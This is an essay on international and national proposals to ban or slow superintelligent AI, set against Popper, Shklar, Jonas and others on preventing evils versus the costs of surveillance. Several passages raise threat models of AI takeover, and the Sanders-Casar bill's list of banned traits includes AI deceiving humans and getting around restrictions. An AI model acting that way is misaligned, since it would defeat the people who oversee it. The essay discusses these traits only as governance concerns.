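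Hayek's main model, a federation with listed powers, has a mixed history. The American Constitution gave Congress power over commerce between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power allowed the federal government to penalize an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, for growing more wheat than his quota, although he used the extra wheat on his own farm. This closely resembles Hayek's example of arbitrary planning, in which an official decides how many pigs to raise. The United States nevertheless remained a democracy, and its voters could have repealed the quota.

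International inspectors have kept to their tasks much better. The IAEA has not tried to run the world's power supply, and the inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons have not taken over the chemical industry. But these bodies have no armies. When North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and built a bomb, the agency could only report it. The inspectors' restraint may come from good rules or from weakness, so we cannot tell from their record how they would behave if they could punish a great power.

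The most promising safeguards keep the necessary powers in different hands. One body could inspect, a court could decide whether somebody had broken a published rule, and national forces could carry out the penalty. Baruch had a version of this idea when he proposed spreading the authority's plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country held them all. The drawback is that any of the bodies may refuse to act in an emergency. Hayek accepted this drawback, writing that nobody can prevent the abuse of power without sometimes also preventing its use for good purposes. Someone who thinks one failure of enforcement would kill everybody will find this much harder to accept, and will be tempted to remove the safeguards one at a time.

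### World authorities for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA. The agency would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect them, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their systems. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. The following month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke favorably of a similar agency.

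Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an even lighter body later in 2023. It would certify governments, rather than companies, for meeting common standards of oversight, and other states could refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. The proposal follows Hayek's model fairly closely, since it leaves enforcement to the member states. In 2024, an advisory body to the United Nations stopped short of recommending an agency with enforcement powers, but said governments might have to consider one if the risks became more serious.

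Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in October 2023. They proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by everybody else, but companies could still build narrower systems.

The consortium resembles Baruch's authority, and its monopoly would also simplify inspection, because any large project outside it would be plainly illegal. But an institution with the only superintelligence might be able to govern the world, whatever its charter allowed, because it could outmaneuver the governments meant to supervise it. Baruch's officials could not have done that by owning every reactor. Baruch wanted his authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognize cheating, but in AI that kind of lead is itself the danger.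 A plain ban, such as those in current treaty drafts, would still need inspectors and penalties, but it would not give its enforcers the forbidden technology.

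## Banning or slowing superintelligence by treaty and law

Supporters of a plain ban have now written down much of what its inspectors would do. They started from a rougher proposal, a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, called the pause better than no moratorium but did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

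Torres attacked the air strikes proposed in this *Time* article, but most of the plan was less dramatic. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods improved. Armies would get no exemption, and the moratorium would have no end date. The air strikes would target clusters built by countries outside the agreement. He did not explain who would judge the intelligence reports behind such a strike.

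Yudkowsky and Soares were more specific in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggested that anyone with more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 should have to accept international monitoring, and that it should be illegal to publish research into more efficient AI techniques. Two months after the book came out, their institute published a full draft treaty.

### Counting chips and operations

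Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as an example for governments to negotiate over, and they describe its numbers as best guesses. In Article I, each country promises not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

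No inspector could test for that before the system existed, and by then it would be too late. The treaty therefore limits things that inspectors can count. Article IV sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, written permission from inspectors |
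| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| More than 10²³, to retrain a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

Developers had already trained models with more computation than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. People could keep running those models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a new system's abilities before training it.

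Article V would require anyone with computing power greater than that of sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, to keep their chips in a registered facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Owners would keep their property, though some with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely.

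The chip limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worth trying. At half their top speed, sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. But the same chips would reach 10²³, the limit for retraining an existing model, in 73 days, so someone with half a million dollars could break that rule on chips that no inspector was monitoring.

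Articles VI and VII extend the monitoring to chip factories and to how registered chips are used. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to data centers. Chips whose use could be verified remotely might allow lighter checks, but Scher and colleagues think such chips are probably two to five years away.

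### Two governments with a veto

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty, and each could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Before a medium-sized training run began anywhere in the world, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve it in writing. A French company training a translation model of that size, for example, would need both signatures and would have to let the technical body examine its code and data, though the inspectors could not take any data away.

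Scher and colleagues base their case for this arrangement on the balance of power. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without stopping anyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They expect most other states to join once the United States and China have agreed, with economic sanctions for some that refuse. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips.

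For violations, the treaty provides for dispute settlement and then what it calls Protective Actions. Pressure would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Those means could include a cyberattack or Yudkowsky's air strike. The registered facilities would also make useful targets, and Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where a government could disable them more easily.

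The ban would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. The suggested conditions for lifting it include years of demonstrated success on alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. But researchers would have to build that consensus by studying weaker systems, and they might never agree that the results carry over. World leaders could also add conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment, and either member of the council could block a relaxation that the other wanted. Under these terms, a government that benefited from the ban could prolong it for a very long time.

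Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse centralized chips, monitored training and records on researchers. They answer that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more, and they propose shared control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. But they say that precedents show only that such measures are feasible, so this one gives a worried citizen no reason to expect restraint.

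### A ban in American law

In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain were seeking bans on superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23.

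The definition of superintelligence appears to have changed between the first summary of the bill and the bill as introduced. The summary from Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have included AI that was only as good as people. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

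The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause would stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is ten times the treaty's upper limit, so the pause would not have covered DeepSeek-V3. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Depending on their view of AI, a president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

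After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before starting development and need approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

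Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

The bill has support from some of the people whose work it would restrict. One of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

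### Does the ban cover AI that people already use?

Reason examined the text in November and found that the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six traits include the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, get around restrictions and hack into computers, and automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even inside a company.

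In their press release, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, their bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories have already built. Read literally, "possess" could also cover someone who downloads a free model that is good at hacking. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expects medical breakthroughs from the technology. But a law that covers many ordinary systems and relies on officials to choose whom to prosecute gives them the kind of discretion Hayek warned about, even if, as supporters could argue, prosecutors would concentrate on dangerous projects.

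Reason also found that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which makes this more serious. A developer may not know which traits a model has until after training it. If regulators already know that most large models have one of the six traits, a jury might decide that training another was reckless.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI industry, objected for other reasons. When he wrote on September 3, the bill's full text was not yet public, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus supported a new AI agency and could accept a pause, even one lasting years. But he thought a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thought the proposal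 neglected the harm AI was already doing, and that its sponsors greatly underestimated how hard it is to measure human-level ability.

Marcus preferred a rule suggested by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more powerful systems only after showing a capable independent authority that they could control them. If nobody could meet that standard, the rule would work as a ban, so it might differ little from the bill in practice. But a developer could end the restriction by presenting good evidence, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. This makes the rule closer to Popper's piecemeal engineering than a permanent ban would be.

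Other opponents emphasize the benefits a ban would give up. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up such benefits. If people alive today died of a disease that better AI could have cured, they would have been sacrificed for safety, although nobody could identify them.

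Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that targets only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and he hopes some Republicans would support it. The narrower scope would address part of the complaint about breadth. Its sponsors would still have to define recursive self-improvement, a term that, according to Reason, the larger bill uses once and never defines.

### Limits that companies or regulators could raise

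Several industry leaders want something between a ban and a race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this in "We must pace the frontier". On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior.

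Counting operations has a similar weakness, because the count is only correlated with danger. A bad measure is easier to replace in an agreement among a few companies than in a treaty, and such an agreement would not require monitoring the general public. But it would not bind a company that refused to join, and the companies would be setting their own limits.

Members of Congress have drafted several proposals, none of them law, that would give a regulator more power over AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. The government could also block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of the measures would not take effect for eighteen months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval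 before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

| Proposal | Who is monitored | What is banned | Who decides | How it ends | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's 2023 article | Buyers of GPUs and owners of large clusters | Training above a falling limit | States, by agreement | No end date | Air strikes if necessary |
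| Draft treaty | Owners of large clusters, chipmakers, AI researchers | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, with a technical body | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Developers of advanced AI | Superintelligence and its "precursors"; training from 10²⁵ operations during the pause | Congress and a new department | The pause ends when the department is staffed and has rules; the ban is permanent | Up to 20 years in prison, corporate death penalty |
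| OpenAI's proposal | AI laboratories | Passing an agreed limit without adequate safeguards | The laboratories, by agreement | Each limit gives way once safeguards are adequate | Agreement among the laboratories |
| SAFE AI Act draft | AI companies, by evaluators on site | Models judged dangerous, and growth above any limit the government sets | A regulator in the Commerce Department | When Congress changes the law | Blocked models and liability for harm |

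Unlike Bostrom's Panopticon, which would put a camera on everyone, these plans would most heavily monitor a few companies and the owners of expensive machines. The main exception is the treaty's control of research, which would involve monitoring people as well as equipment.

### Forbidding research

Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would enforce this partly through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programs. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, but accept that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

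This is the most intrusive clause in any of the proposals. A limit on chips restricts how people use a rare and expensive machine, but a limit on research also restricts what scientists may investigate or tell a colleague. The treaty would also limit developers to a list of approved techniques for medium-sized training runs, which is closer to Hayek's planner than to his highway code.

Scher and colleagues don't like the clause either, and call research restrictions "normally a bad idea". They defend it because the limits on computing power would not last without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer needs no permission for 10²². Inspectors would then have to look for dangerous training on ordinary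 people's computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. Baruch had similarly defended international ownership of nuclear plants as a strict control that would make wider surveillance unnecessary.

They also mention that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. That precedent supports the critics too, because in one case the government temporarily stopped a journalist from publishing his own work and still failed to keep the information secret. In 1979 it obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish his explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had worked out from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

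In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change what research is forbidden, effective immediately, and the change would last thirty days without a council vote. A researcher might find that last week's project had become illegal. There are good reasons for this power if a dangerous discovery can spread in a day, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle that people should know the rules in advance.

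Popper would also have seen that the treaty could make its own mistakes harder to discover. If the limits are far too strict, or the danger is smaller than governments believe, AI researchers would be best placed to find out, but some of the experiments that could prove it would be illegal. The treaty's exemptions for safety evaluations could allow some of these experiments under supervision, though the body that enforced the ban would then decide who could test whether it was necessary.

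The clause may also have come too late to work as planned. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before systems could do much of the research themselves. After that point, governments would have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, which they wrote would require more invasive measures. By November 2026, according to Reason, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI can do the forbidden research, interviewing a few thousand scientists is not enough. Inspectors would also need to know what customers are asking AI models to do, and people who run a downloaded model on their own chips would be very hard to check without searching their homes.

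## Preventing an evil and imposing an ideal: Popper's asymmetry

Inspectors who searched homes for forbidden AI models would be very intrusive, but they would only be trying to stop people from making a machine that might kill everyone, not to build a perfect society. Much of the philosophical defense of drastic prevention depends on this difference. Its supporters can cite Popper, who advised reformers to work against concrete evils rather than for abstract goods.

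### Three claims that Popper made

Popper states the asymmetry most fully in two endnotes to *The Open Society*. In note 6 to chapter 5, he proposes replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering", meaning the least avoidable suffering for all. He thinks the older formula is apt to produce a benevolent dictatorship. He also considers preventing suffering more urgent than promoting happiness, so the principle covers future dangers as well as present misery.

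Popper gives his reasons in note 2 to chapter 9. A person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, whereas someone who is doing well makes no similar appeal to become even happier. Popper also denies that pleasure can cancel pain, especially when one person feels the pain and another the pleasure. Utilitarians treat pain as negative pleasure on a single scale, so they hold that enough pleasure can cancel any pain. Popper admits that rational argument cannot completely settle the question.

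These notes concern how much weight suffering should have. In the Brussels lecture, Popper adds that people can agree on the worst evils of their society much more easily than on an ideal. Those who suffer from poverty or disease can describe it to others, but people know ideal societies only from their own dreams and those of "poets and prophets". His advice to attack evils directly, without first designing an ideal society, is a separate claim about method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he compared this method to science, which in his view progresses by eliminating false theories.

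A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Toby Ord, who proposed the Long Reflection, argues in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that nobody can plausibly and coherently maintain an asymmetry between suffering and happiness. Someone who worries about AI mainly because future people would miss out on happiness likewise cannot rely on Popper's view that suffering counts for more than happiness, but can still argue that everyone agrees extinction is bad.

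### Everybody's evil

That agreement is the core of the defense. A Catholic, a communist and a libertarian want different societies, but all of those societies need people. A government that prevents extinction therefore does not have to choose between their ideals. Popper's planner has to suppress rivals because only one blueprint can be carried out, but hardly anyone has a rival blueprint in which humanity dies out. Cremer and Kemp, who accuse the field of imposing its own ideal, make an exception for extinction for much the same reason.

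Bostrom extends this argument to the means of prevention. He writes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably favor much more of it if it were "truly necessary" to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He thinks people who value national sovereignty might likewise prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. This is plausible, but most of the disagreement is about whether such measures are necessary. Two citizens who both dread a catastrophe will not accept the same policies if one thinks its probability is 20 percent and the other thinks it is one in ten thousand.

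They may also disagree about which evils to fight first. *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism*, an essay on the lecture, points out that people rank evils differently and that the rankings change. Few people used to count bullying or sexual harassment among society's great problems, and now many do. A government that delays AI to reduce the risk of extinction may also delay a malaria vaccine, and people who fear malaria more have a reasonable complaint.

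Popper's claim is also difficult to apply to AI for another reason. He thought people could agree on evils because those evils "are with us here and now", and someone can always describe them from experience. In 1947 he could have asked survivors of Hiroshima about atomic weapons. Human extinction has not happened, so people can learn about it only from forecasts. They can easily agree that it would be terrible, but Popper's argument gives no reason to expect them to agree that it is coming.

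### Shklar's greatest evil

Judith Shklar (1928–1992), a political theorist whose Jewish family fled Latvia when she was a child, based her account of liberal government on avoiding the worst. Kaufmann explains in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* that she began with a greatest evil, or *summum malum*, which everybody recognizes and wants to escape, rather than a highest good, or *summum bonum*. A profile in Bunk, a history site, quotes her view that liberal democracy had become "more a recipe for survival than a project for the perfectibility of mankind".

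Shklar's work shows that a political theory can start from an evil and remain liberal. But her work is hard to use in defense of worldwide surveillance, because the evil she ranks first is cruelty and the fear it inspires. Cruelty becomes possible when some people have much more power than others, which happens under every government, and she thought only a liberal state under the rule of law could restrain it. Letting officials watch everybody would greatly increase that inequality. Shklar could grant that extinction is worse than cruelty and still ask what would protect people from the officials.

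Michael Walzer, another American political theorist, replied to her in *On Negative Politics* that people who defend themselves against a threat are defending something in particular. Two societies may fear the same invader, one because it wants to protect its religion and the other because it wants to protect its free press. Liberals use defenses such as constitutional government and civil liberties to protect individuals who have plans of their own. On this view, a government that saved everyone's life by abolishing private life would have lost part of what liberals wanted to protect. Defenders of emergency measures can answer that people who die lose their private lives too, while survivors can at least try to regain theirs.

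### Jonas and the bad forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) held views closer to those of people who now fear AI. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology had given people the power to end human life on Earth, and that older moral theories had never had to deal with this power. When forecasts of a technology's distant effects conflict, he wanted people to give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

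Jonas argued that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity. He accepted that people may bet their own money and that a leader may risk a whole nation in an extreme emergency. But the leader may do so only to escape a supreme evil, never to gain a supreme good, because people can live without one. Defenders of drastic prevention need almost exactly this distinction.

Jonas was also a determined critic of utopia. He attacked Marxists, especially the philosopher Ernst Bloch, for hoping that technology would free people from drudgery and make them fully human for the first time. Jonas thought that the Earth could not support the abundance this would require, and that people had always been fully human.

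Yet Jonas seriously considered authoritarian government as a means. A ruler who doesn't need consent can order sacrifices that voters would refuse, and Jonas thought a well-meaning, well-informed tyranny would have some advantages over democracy in an ecological emergency. He doubted that the communist governments of his time would use those advantages well, and their record supports his doubt. Soviet planners, whom local fishermen could not vote out, diverted rivers from the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and by the time the Soviet Union collapsed the lake had lost more than half its water.

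Critics cannot attribute his interest in tyranny to a plan for an ideal society, because he did not want one. His interest also means defenders cannot assume that people who only want to prevent a disaster will avoid authoritarian ideas.

### Smart's world-exploder

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), the philosopher Ninian Smart took Popper's formula literally and imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. If the weapon isn't used, everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally. So if people should only minimize suffering, a view Smart named negative utilitarianism, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought this was plainly wicked. He added that the view would also permit painful murders, since a lifetime of toothache and illness involves far more suffering than being stabbed in the back.

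Some forecasts of AI catastrophe resemble this example. If a superintelligence killed everybody at the same moment and without warning, there might be very little suffering, and a strict negative utilitarian would not object to the deaths themselves.

Smart acknowledged that Popper had two other principles, tolerance of the tolerant and opposition to tyranny, and that someone who blew up the world might violate both. He answered that these principles depend on suffering too. People oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and destroying the world would leave no long run in which misery could occur. His brother J. J. C. Smart argued in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that charity should prevent anyone from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian, since he would have been a "singularly muddle headed" one. That seems right, because Popper called the reduction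 of suffering only one principle of public policy among several.

Popper's colleague John Watkins objected that life could evolve again after the explosion, perhaps with more suffering than before. To be sure of ending pain, the ruler would have to make life permanently impossible, which nobody can do. J. J. C. Smart replied that hundreds of millions of years without pain would still be a great success by the ruler's standard. Watkins's objection also makes the wrong of killing everyone depend on what might evolve afterwards, but most people object to the killing for other reasons.

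Later philosophers' replies come closer to explaining why such killing would be wrong. Some count it as a harm to frustrate people's wish to go on living, even if their deaths are painless. Clark Wolf adds a theory of rights, under which policymakers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, argues that traditional utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, have the same problem. They would have to kill everyone if they could replace humanity with beings whose total well-being was even slightly greater. For example, give the future these invented scores:

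| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity continues | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone dies painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and new beings take over | 300 | 120 | 180 |

A negative utilitarian prefers the second row, because it has the least suffering, and a traditional utilitarian prefers the third. Neither theory supports the remaining option, the continuation of humanity. Utilitarians often reply that good people should develop a strong disposition against killing, even if killing would produce the best result in a particular case. Knutsson answers that if killing everyone would produce the best result, it might be best for at least one president or dictator to be prepared to do it.

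The world-exploder objection therefore doesn't refute Popper, but it shows that a defender of prevention gains little from the claim that suffering matters more than happiness. The defender needs to say that death is a great evil even when painless, or that killing people wrongs them. Nearly everyone believes this, so the defense can still appeal to wide agreement.

### The ideal inside "existential catastrophe"

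People agree much less about existential catastrophe, because the term also covers lost potential. As Cremer and Kemp objected, nobody can identify such a loss without some view of what humanity should become.

The essay on Popper's lecture raises a more general version of this problem. If a good society must be free of every evil, a long enough list of evils might amount to a utopian blueprint. The essay gives a fair answer. A government that relieves severe pain is not trying to produce ecstasy, because people can be free of pain without being ecstatic. Similarly, people who have avoided extinction can do what they like next. But people have not avoided the loss of their potential until they have fulfilled a good part of it, or at least kept the option open.

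Torres finds such an ideal in the campaign to ban superintelligence. Torres's Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares use "humanity" to include technologically altered descendants, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without what they would call human extinction. A 2024 report from their institute said that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Yudkowsky has also said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he added that nobody faces this choice.

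These statements support Torres's claim that the institute has a vision of the future, but they are weaker evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do not care whether our species dies out. Yudkowsky alone made the most startling remarks, and several are musings or answers to hypothetical questions. In one of these conversations he saw a case for letting people choose eternal youth without enhancing their brains, which would be strange if he wanted to get rid of humans.

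More surprisingly, Torres also wants a ban, and a permanent one, because they think an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone and doubt that anybody could ever control one. So Torres and the people they accuse could support the same treaty today. But if researchers convincingly solved the alignment problem, Yudkowsky and Soares would want to lift the ban, while Torres would want to keep it, because Torres does not believe in such solutions and dislikes the future they are meant to bring.

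Jonas would probably have taken Torres's side. His central rule was that the effects of our actions must be compatible with the continuation of "genuine human life", and he distrusted attempts to redesign human beings. The word "genuine" contains an ideal, as "potential" does, but it favors nearly the opposite future. A shared fear of extinction can therefore justify starting a ban, but it does not settle when the ban should end. Officials who kept the ban because they disliked a transhumanist future, or lifted it because they wanted one, would be choosing an ideal for everyone else.

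Bostrom avoided most of this in his 2019 paper. He mentioned a version of the vulnerable world hypothesis based on existential catastrophe but chose a lower threshold of mass death or lasting economic collapse. People can regard the death of 15 percent of humanity as a disaster without having an opinion about digital minds. The economic part is slightly less neutral, since a few people would welcome a much smaller economy if nobody starved, but it is far from a blueprint for an ideal society. Proposals that use a threshold like this can much more plausibly claim to impose no ideal.

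### Rulers who promised to prevent a disaster

Totalitarian rulers have promised to prevent disasters as well as to create a better world. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler claimed to be preventing human extinction. He wrote that if the Jews triumphed with the help of Marxism, the planet would once again move through space without human beings. In February 1931, Stalin told Soviet managers that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and that its enemies would crush it unless it caught up in ten years.

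Both regimes also had an ideal, one a racially pure empire and the other a classless society, so Popper's account of utopian politics still applies to them. But a supporter could go along with the violence without sharing the ideal. Someone who believed only in the danger could see the terror as self-defense.

Defenders of drastic prevention can reply that the danger Hitler claimed to be preventing was imaginary, and that he silenced the people who would have said so. Both points are true, and they give citizens a useful way to test such claims, by asking whether critics are free to examine the evidence and publish what they find. Researchers today argue openly about AI risk.

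Stalin's warning is a harder case because the danger was real. Germany invaded a little over ten years after his speech, and some of the factories built in those years made tanks that helped defeat the invaders. But to industrialize, the government also seized grain from peasants, and the famine of 1932–1933 killed millions of them. Someone can believe the factories saved the country without accepting that the famine was necessary, and economic historians still argue about how much the brutality contributed to growth. Even when a government correctly forecasts a danger and should act on it, its methods may be unjustified.

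### The suffering that control would cause

Popper's principle also applies to the people living under a system of control. In the lecture he tells reformers to look for ways to meet an evil "without creating worse evils". His formula concerns avoidable suffering, so a government that could prevent a catastrophe in two ways would have to justify the extra suffering caused by the harsher one. He also wanted unavoidable suffering, such as hunger during a food shortage, to be shared as equally as possible. By that standard it would be wrong to place nearly all the burden of surveillance on a minority the police already distrust.

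If only suffering counted, surveillance could be worse than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people after a week of agony each, which comes to roughly 150 million years of suffering. A surveillance state that made only one person in a hundred miserable would keep 80 million people suffering all the time, and would exceed that total in less than two years. If the catastrophe had only a 10 percent chance of happening without the surveillance, the state would exceed the expected total in about ten weeks.

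Hardly anyone would conclude from this that extinction is better than two years of surveillance. The calculation gives no weight to death itself, or to the 99 people in a hundred who were living normally. Once those count, preventing extinction can outweigh a great deal of misery, as most people think it should. But the defenders of control then cannot dismiss the other losses it would cause on the grounds that they involve no suffering. A woman loses her privacy when an officer watches her, even if she never finds out and so never feels afraid.

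Popper's rule against trading one person's misery for another's happiness also limits what defenders of surveillance can count as a benefit. On his view, they may weigh the suffering of people under surveillance against the deaths and suffering it would prevent, but they may not add the joys of 10⁵² future people to the benefits. In the lecture, Popper also called it trivially true that man's ultimate future could be "nothing more splendid than his ultimate extinction". He did not regard this as a reason to neglect the living, and wrote that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. Preventing an AI catastrophe within a few decades would fall under those duties.

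### One danger, two means

A government may have to remake the world to achieve even a purely negative goal. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* argues that ending suffering throughout the living world would take a global bioengineering project of unparalleled ambition, which would in effect be the utopian planning that Popper abhorred. Popper could answer that he only wanted to reduce avoidable suffering and never proposed to abolish pain in every animal. That answer shows that the goal has to be limited as well as negative.

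Governments can pursue the same goal by different means. Two countries might both want to stop anyone from secretly training a superintelligence. One might send inspectors to every site with many AI chips. The other might require everyone to wear cameras and microphones, as in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, so that officials can spot people working on a forbidden system.

| | Chip inspection | Universal monitor |
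| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is under observation | Operators of large computing sites | Everyone, nearly all the time |
| What officials learn | Where the chips are and what they are computing | What people say, read and do |
| What a false alarm means | A company has to account for its equipment | An officer questions or detains a person |
| How people can end it | The inspectors stop coming | Campaigners must organize while officials watch them |
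| What a later ruler inherits | A list of chips and data centers | A record of everybody's life |

Monitoring everyone in the world could produce far more false suspicions than inspecting registered sites, even with a much lower error rate. If monitors wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would be investigating about 8,000 innocent people a day. If inspectors wrongly suspected one in a hundred of 10,000 registered sites each day, they would be investigating the operators of 100 sites.

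Neither country could easily tell whether its policy was preventing a catastrophe. Twenty years without a superintelligence would look the same whether the policy had worked or nobody could have built one anyway. Both could test parts of their systems, for example by hiding some chips or asking volunteers to behave like rogue programmers. But harm from chip inspection would be easier to notice, because most of society would be unchanged and people could compare the inspected industry with others. If everybody wore a monitor and gradually became more timid, the change would be harder to notice because there would be no unmonitored people to compare them with.

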